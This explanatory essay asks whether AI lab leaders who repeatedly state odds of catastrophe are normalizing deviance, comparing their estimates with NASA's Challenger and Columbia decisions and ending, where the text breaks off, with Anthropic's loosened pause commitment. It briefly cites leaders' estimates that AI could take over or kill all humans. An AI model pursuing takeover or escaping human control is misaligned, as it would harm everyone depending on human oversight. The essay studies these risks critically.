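# Normalization of deviance and habituation to stated catastrophe odds in AI labs

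## What AI leaders say about catastrophe, and the argument that repetition numbs

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who lead or work at these companies have said for years that AI might cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size, and some give a probability. Insiders call this p(doom), short for the probability of doom. A plainer name for the probability a person gives in public is "stated catastrophe odds." The figures most often quoted from people in or near the labs lie between 10% and 25%. The labs are still racing to build the technology, and each keeps going partly because it expects its rivals to.

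One charge against AI leaders is that repeatedly talking about catastrophe while continuing their work dulls them, their staff and their audiences to the danger. The charge draws on sociology, psychology and ethics. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied NASA, coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept what it once considered a warning sign by its own standards. Psychologists use "habituation" to mean that a response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tiredness or dulled senses. Philosophers speak of "dirty hands" when someone does wrong in doing what is, all things considered, right, and some worry that such acts corrupt the people who commit them.

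### The odds, and what they are odds of

In September 2026, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning, and a senior colleague backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that lawmakers, investors and ordinary people were now asking why anyone would race towards something its own builders think could destroy us. Axios said it would be like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. A few days later Elon Musk made a similar criticism, more rudely. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news report on a summit in Los Angeles, said he found it absurd that people at OpenAI and Anthropic speak of a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like.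 Musk has given much the same odds while raising money for his own lab, xAI.

AI leaders give similar-sounding odds for different events. On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term and then, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He gave no time period or conditions for either figure. The two add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a mixed outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely. Journalists have since supplied their own versions of the bad outcome. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes "badly" to cover a broad class of large harms, including misuse, while Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI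 wiping out*, describes the future in question as "our existence".

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has given nearly the same odds for three different outcomes. He told CBS in 2025 that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", and called that a "wild guess", as quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's report of a public conversation, gives his figure for catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years as 20%. Royle reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, though a takeover need not kill everyone.

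Musk's odds have been retold as the odds of a different outcome. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In a July 2026 interview, the editor of The Economist presented the figure to him as the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He neither corrected her nor repeated the number, but said that the risk was "not zero".

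Evan Hubinger is the most exact of the four. He leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Newport reproduces the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The quoted estimate gives a period but no condition. It is less clear whether Hubinger intended one, because Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarizes him as saying that present risks are low and that the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards. A 10% risk without safeguards is compatible with a much smaller overall risk if one expects the safeguards to appear.

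So it would be a mistake to average these figures or read them as a trend over time. The difference between Hinton's 20% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean that Hubinger sees less risk, or that his figure covers a worse outcome and a shorter period.

Many executives give no number. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. When Royle asked for her odds, she answered "It's not zero" and said that anything further would be guessing. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" and described himself as an optimist, without giving a figure. The statements of OpenAI's Sam Altman have changed over time. In December 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry, traced his remarks from 2015, when he said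 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", to late 2023, when he said he did not think we would all go extinct. By September 2026 he was telling reporters that the industry was sailing in unknown waters, again without a figure.

The heads of the largest technology firms, by contrast, mostly dismissed the risk of extinction or kept quiet about it, the Obsolete Newsletter found. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the worry overhyped. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the labs depend on, described end-of-the-world predictions as "not grounded in science" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Meta also builds large models, and Zuckerberg has never made a habit of stating odds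 of catastrophe, so numbing from repeated talk of doom cannot fully explain why companies keep building them.

### What a stated probability is

Nobody can calculate the odds of AI catastrophe from past cases, the way an insurer counts drivers and claims to estimate that one driver in twenty will make a claim this year. Nobody has watched a hundred civilizations build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and recorded how many survived. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that p(doom) is shorthand for a best guess.

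The guess is a degree of belief, based on whatever evidence and arguments the speaker has. Someone who says 10% reports being about as confident of disaster as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Two people with the same evidence may differ. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who heads AMI Labs, thinks the danger is a lot less likely than nuclear holocaust, while Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, says 99.99%. A stated number may also not be the speaker's own unaided estimate. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he lowers it to 10% to 20% to allow for people he knows who think the risk is smaller. Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" can be a way of saying that the technology is unprecedented and nobody knows. Hinton comes close to this when he says that the experts agree the probability is above 1% and below 99%.

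The numbers still have meaning, but there are limits to how anyone can check them. Ten years without disaster would not show that Hubinger was wrong, since an event with a probability a little over 10% usually doesn't happen. An observer can still check whether a person's estimate changes with the evidence and whether the person acts as someone with that estimate would. If a lab chief's estimate or actions stopped responding in these ways, that would show numbing, even though nobody knows the true risk.

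### Amodei's objection to the dice

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay in favour of slowing the most advanced AI work and regulating it. He argues that builders and governments can change the size of the risk, and he disagrees with people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster". In his view, whether terrorists can use a model to build a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, builders and governments can make the risk very small.

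He is right about the dice, which explains part of the puzzle. A person who gives 25% and goes on building isn't necessarily accepting a one-in-four gamble for the rewards. He may think his own company's work lowers the risk, especially if he also thinks someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing. The Boeing comparison is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Passengers can prevent a crash by refusing to board, but the other labs would keep working if one lab refused to build.

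But an overall forecast already includes the forecaster's guesses about what people will choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amodei thinks disaster has a 5% chance if the world is careful and a 45% chance if it is careless, and that he considers the two cases equally likely. His overall figure is then the average of the two, 25%. Telling him that choices matter does not lower this figure, because he has already counted them. It only shows what would have to change for the figure to fall. If he has not counted them, and the 25% applies only to a careless world, he has not yet given his overall odds.

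Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. This commitment depends on whether safe AI is possible, so no particular probability of disaster triggers it. A person could put the odds of disaster at 25%, or at 60%, and still believe that safe AI is possible. So the objection leaves open whether anything the company does depends on the number its chief executive gives.

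Because the risk depends on what people in the labs notice, refuse and delay, it could rise if they become less alert, a consequence Amodei does not draw. If the odds were fixed, numbness would be sad but would not change them. Anyone who accepts his view that they are not fixed therefore has more reason to take the charge of numbing seriously.

### Four kinds of numbing

"They have gone numb" can mean at least four things, and each can occur without the others. One is dulled feeling. A researcher who lay awake over extinction in her first year at a lab might lose that dread and sleep soundly, yet still put the risk at 15%, block models for the same test failures as she would have then, and argue for delay when the evidence gets worse.

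A lowered estimate is a different matter. A lab chief who used to say 20% now says 5%, and can point to no finding or argument that would account for the change. The prospect frightens him as much as it ever did, his company's rules are as strict as before, and he would slow the work if his number went back up. (Where there is a good reason for the fall, the right word for it is learning.)

When a standard loosens, the members of a release committee are as afraid as before and their estimate of the risk is the same, but it now takes a higher estimate to make them act. They might publish a paragraph in the safety report about a test result that would have made them postpone the launch two years ago.

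Finally, leaders can stop acting on changes in their own estimates. For example, an executive might raise her odds of catastrophe from 10% to 25% after bad news from the lab. She is more frightened, and her staff follow every existing rule. But the budget, hiring plan and launch date are the same as they would have been at 10%, because no company rule refers to her estimate and she does not change the plans herself.

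Real people are harder to sort, and Musk's remarks point both ways. Asked in July 2026 why he now seemed relaxed about killer robots, he said he had decided to "look on the bright side", since he could see no way of stopping the technology. That sounds like dulled feeling, but The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, a write-up of the same interview, also quotes him saying that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. He may feel the fear but have given up acting on it, which would put him nearer to the executive with the unchanged launch date. Tone is poor evidence of what someone feels. The TechRadar reporter heard Amodei give his 25% "blithely", but a chief executive who has had the question many times and is still worried would also be likely to sound calm on a conference stage.

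### The argument in four steps

With the terms separated, the charge comes out as follows.

1. People in the frontier labs repeatedly voice high odds of catastrophe.
2. Repetition without visible harm weakens the response to the danger.
3. A weaker response loosens the labs' standards or their conduct.
4. So voicing the odds while racing makes disaster likelier.

The argument's first step is that AI leaders often talk about catastrophe. This is true of Musk and some senior people at Anthropic. It is much less true of Google, and OpenAI's chief executive spent several years saying less about extinction. Even Amodei does not always give odds. Four months after giving his 25% estimate, he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long essay on AI's risks, in which he warned readers that nothing was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

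The second step is a psychological claim, and much depends on which response weakens and whether it weakens in the speakers, their colleagues or the public. A finding that people feel less the tenth time they hear a warning would support only the claim that repetition dulls feeling. The public doesn't write a lab's release rules, but a bored public could still affect them indirectly by easing political pressure on the company.

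The third step of the argument returns to sociology, this time the sociology of organizations, and is the most open to objection. Surgeons, for example, work better once they lose their horror of blood. Standards may hold even as dread fades if written rules, outside inspectors and the habit of checking stay in place. Standards may also slip without any numbing, because a rival has just released something better.

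The last step is partly a causal claim and partly an ethical one. The causal claim is that a lab which races and warns is more dangerous than a lab which races and says nothing. This is far from obvious, because warnings can also attract regulators and money for safety research, and prompt employees to object. Racing while warning may well be more dangerous than not racing, but the racing alone could explain that. The ethical part concerns what the speakers owe to others once they have named the danger, and whether carrying on regardless makes them worse judges of it. Someone could accept the first three steps and still want the labs to keep publishing their odds, because silence would leave outsiders less able to intervene.

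## How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a failed joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had been finding heat damage in the boosters' joints since 1981, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

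The Commission concluded that NASA and its contractor had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it before. Vaughan studied the same records for most of a decade and disagreed. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she sums up her finding as "mistake, not misconduct". By her account, following NASA's procedures led the people who approved the launches to believe the damage was safe. The disagreement matters for the charge that people have grown numb to a danger, because someone who gambles knowingly still sees the danger.

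### The joint

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol built it in segments, which crews then stacked. At each joint, the rim of one segment slotted into a U-shaped groove in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around the joint to seal the gap between the metal parts, and putty on the inner side was supposed to keep burning gas away from the rubber. When the motor ignited, the pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary O-ring tight into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

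Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But in 1977, Thiokol filled a case with water under high pressure and found that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, opening the gap between them when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, thought it would. One of them, Leon Ray, recommended a redesign, and a 1979 memo he drafted called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker metal spacers, and a review committee approved the motor in 1980.

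More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent. That December they moved the joint from category 1R, in which a part has a backup, to category 1, in which a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules called for backups, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers told the Commission that they had still believed the joint had a backup in all but the worst cases.

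### Five steps from warning to launch

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After its second flight, that November, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The ring was in a field joint, one of the joints between the large segments, and no later inspection of a field joint found deeper erosion. Marshall did not report the damage at the top-level review before the next flight or enter it in the system for tracking faults. There was little more damage for two years. Flight 41-B, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a report.

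In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes five steps that the people responsible for the boosters repeated from flight to flight. The Commission's record of the period between 41-B and the next mission, 41-C, shows all five.

1. A signal of potential danger appears. Workers taking a booster apart after 41-B found a charred patch on an O-ring, about an inch long and up to 0.05 inches deep.
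2. Officials recognize the signal. Thiokol filed its problem report, and Marshall opened a record of its own.
3. Engineers review the evidence. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held.
4. Officials accept the risk. Marshall's record stated that the damage was no bar to future launches, and on 30 March NASA's top-level review approved 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
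5. The shuttle flies. 41-C took off on 6 April and landed safely, with erosion in another ring.

Each decision to accept erosion became the starting point for the next. Under the original design, any erosion was a warning. After mission 41-C, engineers had predicted, tested and flown with erosion of less than 0.090 inches, so only a deeper or more unusual burn would alarm them. Vaughan argues that each acceptance set a numerical standard, which became a precedent once the shuttle landed safely.

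The numbers were less reliable than they looked. The ring in the test had lost only about 5% more rubber than the predicted maximum. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix he wrote as a member of the Commission, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the erosion formula came from fitting a curve to scattered data. Some points lay at twice the value on the curve, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. He also objected to officials who claimed a safety factor of three because the burns had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

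A leak test made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to find leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. As it did, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints, near the booster's exhaust, rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew the test contributed to the damage, but they preferred the burns to an undetected leak. The choice was defensible, but it also gave them an explanation for the damage and a reason to expect more.

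### Two worse warnings in 1985

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Commission that the grease between the rings was as black as coal. He suspected the cold, because cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly when a gap opens. Thiokol tested this on a bench over the following months. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

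In February, before those results, Thiokol had told Marshall that cold made leaks past the primary ring more likely. It called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's 18-page briefing for the next level of review mentioned temperature, but the top level had only one page on the rings, which did not mention cold.

In June inspectors opened a nozzle joint from 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas had started to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's final launch.

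Mulloy's reason was that engineers had concluded the ring was faulty from the start and the low-pressure leak check had missed it, and that technicians were now checking later boosters at the higher pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why he had not put the same constraint on the field joints. The limit of 0.090 inches had just proved wrong in one kind of joint, and the case for flying with damage in the other kind relied on the same sort of analysis. Mulloy replied that he had not really thought about the question before, and repeated his explanation about the leak check. That explanation could account for the one ring, but it gave no new support to the prediction that had failed.

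By now some engineers were badly worried. At the end of July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its members began a report with "HELP!" because other departments were holding up the work. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Marshall had been pressing to close old entries, and when the Commission asked Russell why he had made the recommendation, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, in an entry that Mulloy called an error.

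### The eve of the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the launch site to cool to about 22°F overnight and to be about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah drew up charts on the danger to the O-rings and presented them to NASA by telephone that evening. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

According to testimony in the Commission's report, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy said the data did not change the existing case for flying. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When the others asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't.

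Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior executive, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended the launch.

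Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol usually had to prove to NASA that it was ready to launch, but this time he felt he had to prove that it wasn't: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Shifting the burden of proof in this way can loosen a standard without anyone changing a number, because uncertain evidence that would have stopped a launch now allows it.

The engineers also had better evidence than they used. People on the call compared only the flights with damaged rings, which included both warm and cold launches. Including the flights without damage shows that damage was more common in colder launches. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage to a field joint, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched the next morning.

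### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan expected to find misconduct. She closely studied the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and found that NASA staff had followed the rules in each case. At NASA, for instance, a waiver was a signed document showing that engineers had given a problem an extra review, but when commissioners heard that Mulloy had waived a constraint, they thought he had ignored it. NASA used the phrase "acceptable risk" for whatever danger remained after engineers had done what they could. Feynman was astonished to find the phrase on charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the shuttle too.

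"Deviance", as Vaughan uses the word, is a departure from what the design led people to expect, and it can grow while everyone obeys the rules. The engineers at NASA were following the safety protocols, although Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the deviations as departures from them. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan called what happened an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger".

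Vaughan gives three causes and says that none would have been enough alone. One is the work group's own role, which she calls the production of culture. The engineers and managers who dealt with the boosters came to share a belief that the damage was tolerable, as they repeatedly analyzed it and shuttles kept landing safely. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared many of the earlier charts classifying the risk as acceptable.

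"Culture of production" is her term for the pressures the group took for granted. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget, and NASA had promised frequent flights to keep its funding. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect trade-offs between safety, cost and schedule. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster whose parachutes failed sank and was expensive to replace, while eroded rings cost little.

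Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's layers and divisions hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody means to hide it. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review were cut to ten minutes and two pages by the top level, and the doubts were lost along the way. NASA's outside safety regulators visited only occasionally and relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

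The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, as when 41-D had damage in August 1984 but the next two flights had none. Others looked weak because they seemed to have a cause that would not recur. After 51-C, for example, Thiokol noted that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By 1985, when eight of the nine flights had damage or signs of heat in their joints, the warnings had become routine.

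Vaughan writes that repeated bureaucratic use had neutralized the word "catastrophe" at NASA. It was an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 parts of the shuttle were in the same category as the boosters. Outsiders later read Boisjoly's 1985 memo, which said a failed joint would be a "catastrophe", as an alarm, but managers and engineers who wanted to tell each other that they were worried spoke of having "a bad day". This part of her work comes closest to the charge that AI leaders dull people by talking of doom, although it concerns how colleagues read a word and is little evidence of what they felt. She may also underrate Boisjoly's memo, which went well beyond the official category by describing his "honest and very real fear" and spelling out that he meant the loss of human life.

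Pressure on cost and schedule did not have the same effect everywhere. Feynman found that standards had also slipped for the shuttle's main engines. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked, officials set the limit at the running time at which the earliest cracks had appeared. They also argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. But Feynman did not find this decline among the people who checked the flight software. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated every error found late as serious. These people worked for the same agency on the same shuttle, so the culture of production cannot by itself explain why standards fell.

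### Did they know they were gambling?

Feynman compared the decisions to keep flying to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. Vaughan replies that nobody at NASA thought they were gambling, because they believed their calculations and tests. The record before 1986 supports her on this point. Engineers and managers approved the flights together, and until the night before the Challenger launch, even Boisjoly agreed that the risk was acceptable.

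The managers' belief that the joints were safe does not fully excuse them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's evidence weakens the claim that they knew much more than the claim that they should have known. By July 1985 they had data from a ring with nearly twice the maximum predicted erosion, and from a bench test in which cold rubber lost contact with the metal for ten minutes. Vaughan's finding that nobody broke the rules is also open to dispute. The Commission cited a NASA requirement that staff report launch constraints to the next level of management, and found that managers at that level apparently did not know about this constraint.

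Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's account for a different reason. After reading her draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch as hard as anyone, and an explanation based on culture and structure seemed to leave no room for that. Vaughan reports that the other participants did not contest her interpretation and that several said it had helped them understand what they had done. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who approved a fatal launch have some reason to welcome a theory in which the system produced the mistake.

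Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, argued in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. In his view, managers had authority that the engineers lacked, and they used it the night before the launch. Vaughan answers that the same three causes were at work that night as in earlier years, and that everyone on the call, including the dissenters, kept to the usual ways of deciding.

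On the best reading of the evidence, each of them is partly right. Power explains much of what happened on the evening before the launch, but little about the years when Thiokol's engineers were signing the charts themselves. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, told the Commission that he had decided not to take the engineers' concerns to the next level. "Structural secrecy" is a poor name for one person's choice to keep something from his superiors. Yet the managers could override the engineers so easily partly because the engineers had agreed for years that burned rings were safe to fly.

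Hindsight affects all of these judgments. The investigators knew which part had failed, so they searched for bad decisions about that part. Vaughan notes that of the 15 working engineers on the call, the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. One of her examples of bias is less convincing. She says the Commission misreported Leon Ray's 1977 memo as calling the joint's design unacceptable, when he wrote that making no change to it would be unacceptable. The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes his wording correctly, and Ray's 1979 draft was harsher.

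Her own concept has the same problem. Engineers accept small anomalies in every complex machine, and when nothing goes wrong people call it experience. If only a later disaster distinguishes normalized deviance from experience, the term explains nothing. Feynman's test, which people can apply beforehand, is whether they understand why the anomaly happens and what limits it. It was clear before the accident that the engineers did not understand the O-ring damage this well, because they were still arguing about how far the joint opened and one ring had already gone well past the limit.

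### Two sets of odds

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and he reported that the high ones came from working engineers and the low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, an independent consultant estimated the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

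The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers' estimate. A safety officer who had gone through nearly 2,900 flights found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate for a mature rocket a little below 1 in 100. He thought that officials either gave management's figure to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or sincerely believed it and had lost touch with their own engineers. People who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 were still helping to launch the shuttle, which suggests that they could come to accept damage without lowering their estimate of the risk.

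Neither figure was for a launch in freezing weather. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the flight record to estimate how the chance of O-ring damage changed with temperature. They then estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Unlike the odds that AI leaders give, these estimates rest on a record of past flights. The 31°F estimate is still a long extrapolation, because no earlier shuttle had launched with its joints below 53°F. The evidence that cold increased the risk is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure, and it was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

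### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by predicting that NASA would have another accident, because budget cuts and schedule pressure had returned. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken open the heat shield on the left wing. Launch cameras had recorded the strike. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused, having decided without adequate data that any damage could be repaired after landing.

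Foam had been hitting the shuttles on every mission. The day after the Columbia accident, the head of the shuttle program held up a piece of foam and said of the earlier strikes, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organization, without enough engineering to justify it. In its conclusions, published by Spaceflight Now, the board ranked management practices equally with the foam as a cause of the accident. Feynman's test has the same result for the foam as for the O-rings. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off on almost all flights, even after the accident.

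Vaughan advised the board, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* credits her with writing most of the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the board's report is not an independent test of her theory. But the central facts (the strikes, the refused images and the program manager's remark) would look much the same to someone who had never heard of normalization of deviance.

It is less clear whether the Columbia accident shows that identifying the pattern doesn't help prevent it. The Commission had told NASA plainly in 1986 that it was treating past luck as evidence of safety, and NASA repeated the mistake with a different part. But Vaughan's fuller explanation may never have reached the people in charge. After her book came out, current and former NASA engineers wrote to tell her she was right, but NASA officials didn't contact her until after Columbia, when they asked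 for her advice on changing the organization.

The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, also lost a large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank, but landed safely. This time, BTW Media reports, NASA paused flights and redesigned the tank before launching again.

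## Whether AI labs are normalizing deviance

Vaughan's account of the shuttle gives five conditions that an observer can check in any organization.

1. The organization had a standard before the trouble began.
2. Something happened that violated the standard.
3. People reviewed the event and decided that it was acceptable.
4. The work went on.
5. No harm followed that was serious enough to make them think again.

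AI labs meet some of these conditions some of the time. They do not meet even the first for the overall risk of catastrophe, because nobody set a limit for them to drift from. They have set narrower rules for themselves, and their record on those is mixed. Anthropic's best-known rule change fits Vaughan's theory less well than a small amendment it made the year before.

### No limit on the overall risk

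NASA's management gave a tiny figure for the risk, and the evidence against it was in engineering charts that few outsiders saw. AI leaders, by contrast, give large figures in public, so no commission is needed to establish that they think the technology is dangerous.

A lab chief who expects a 10% chance of disaster and builds anyway may be reckless, but if he would have accepted the same risk three years ago, no standard has moved and his conduct is not "deviance" in Vaughan's sense. His 10% is a forecast. AI leaders have offered many forecasts but have almost never stated a limit, meaning a level of risk at which they would have to stop.

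Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that governments and international bodies have never agreed on a risk threshold for AI, the level of risk above which someone must act, and that AI companies have set their own instead. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on nuclear power and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to measure the risk, and the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life.

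Hubinger estimates a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Spread evenly over the ten years, that is about a 1% chance of death each year for every person alive, or 100 times Starr's limit. The chance of extinction over the decade would have to be about 0.1% or lower to stay within the limit.

The comparison is rough. Hubinger may have meant his figure to apply only if safeguards are missing, though even a tenth of it would be ten times the limit. Engineers can also estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, which nobody can do for superintelligence. And Starr's limit concerns the risk to each individual, while most people would think it worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number to die separately.

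Khlaaf and Myers West would probably dislike this arithmetic. They consider existential risks speculative, and they think AI companies use them, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify weaker safety rules, especially for military AI. But their point about who should set the limit doesn't depend on that view. If the builders' odds are roughly right, the case for letting the public decide is stronger than it was for nuclear power.

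The labs face two separate complaints. The first is that they are taking a risk for which nobody set a limit. This may be the more serious complaint, but it is not about normalization of deviance. The second is that they set limits and then moved them.

### The pause that Anthropic promised

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangers call for which safeguards, or for a halt. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example at helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*,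 the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced these rules with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in force, but some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations to the industry. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

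Anthropic's reason is that the least careful developers set the pace if a careful company stops while the rest carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

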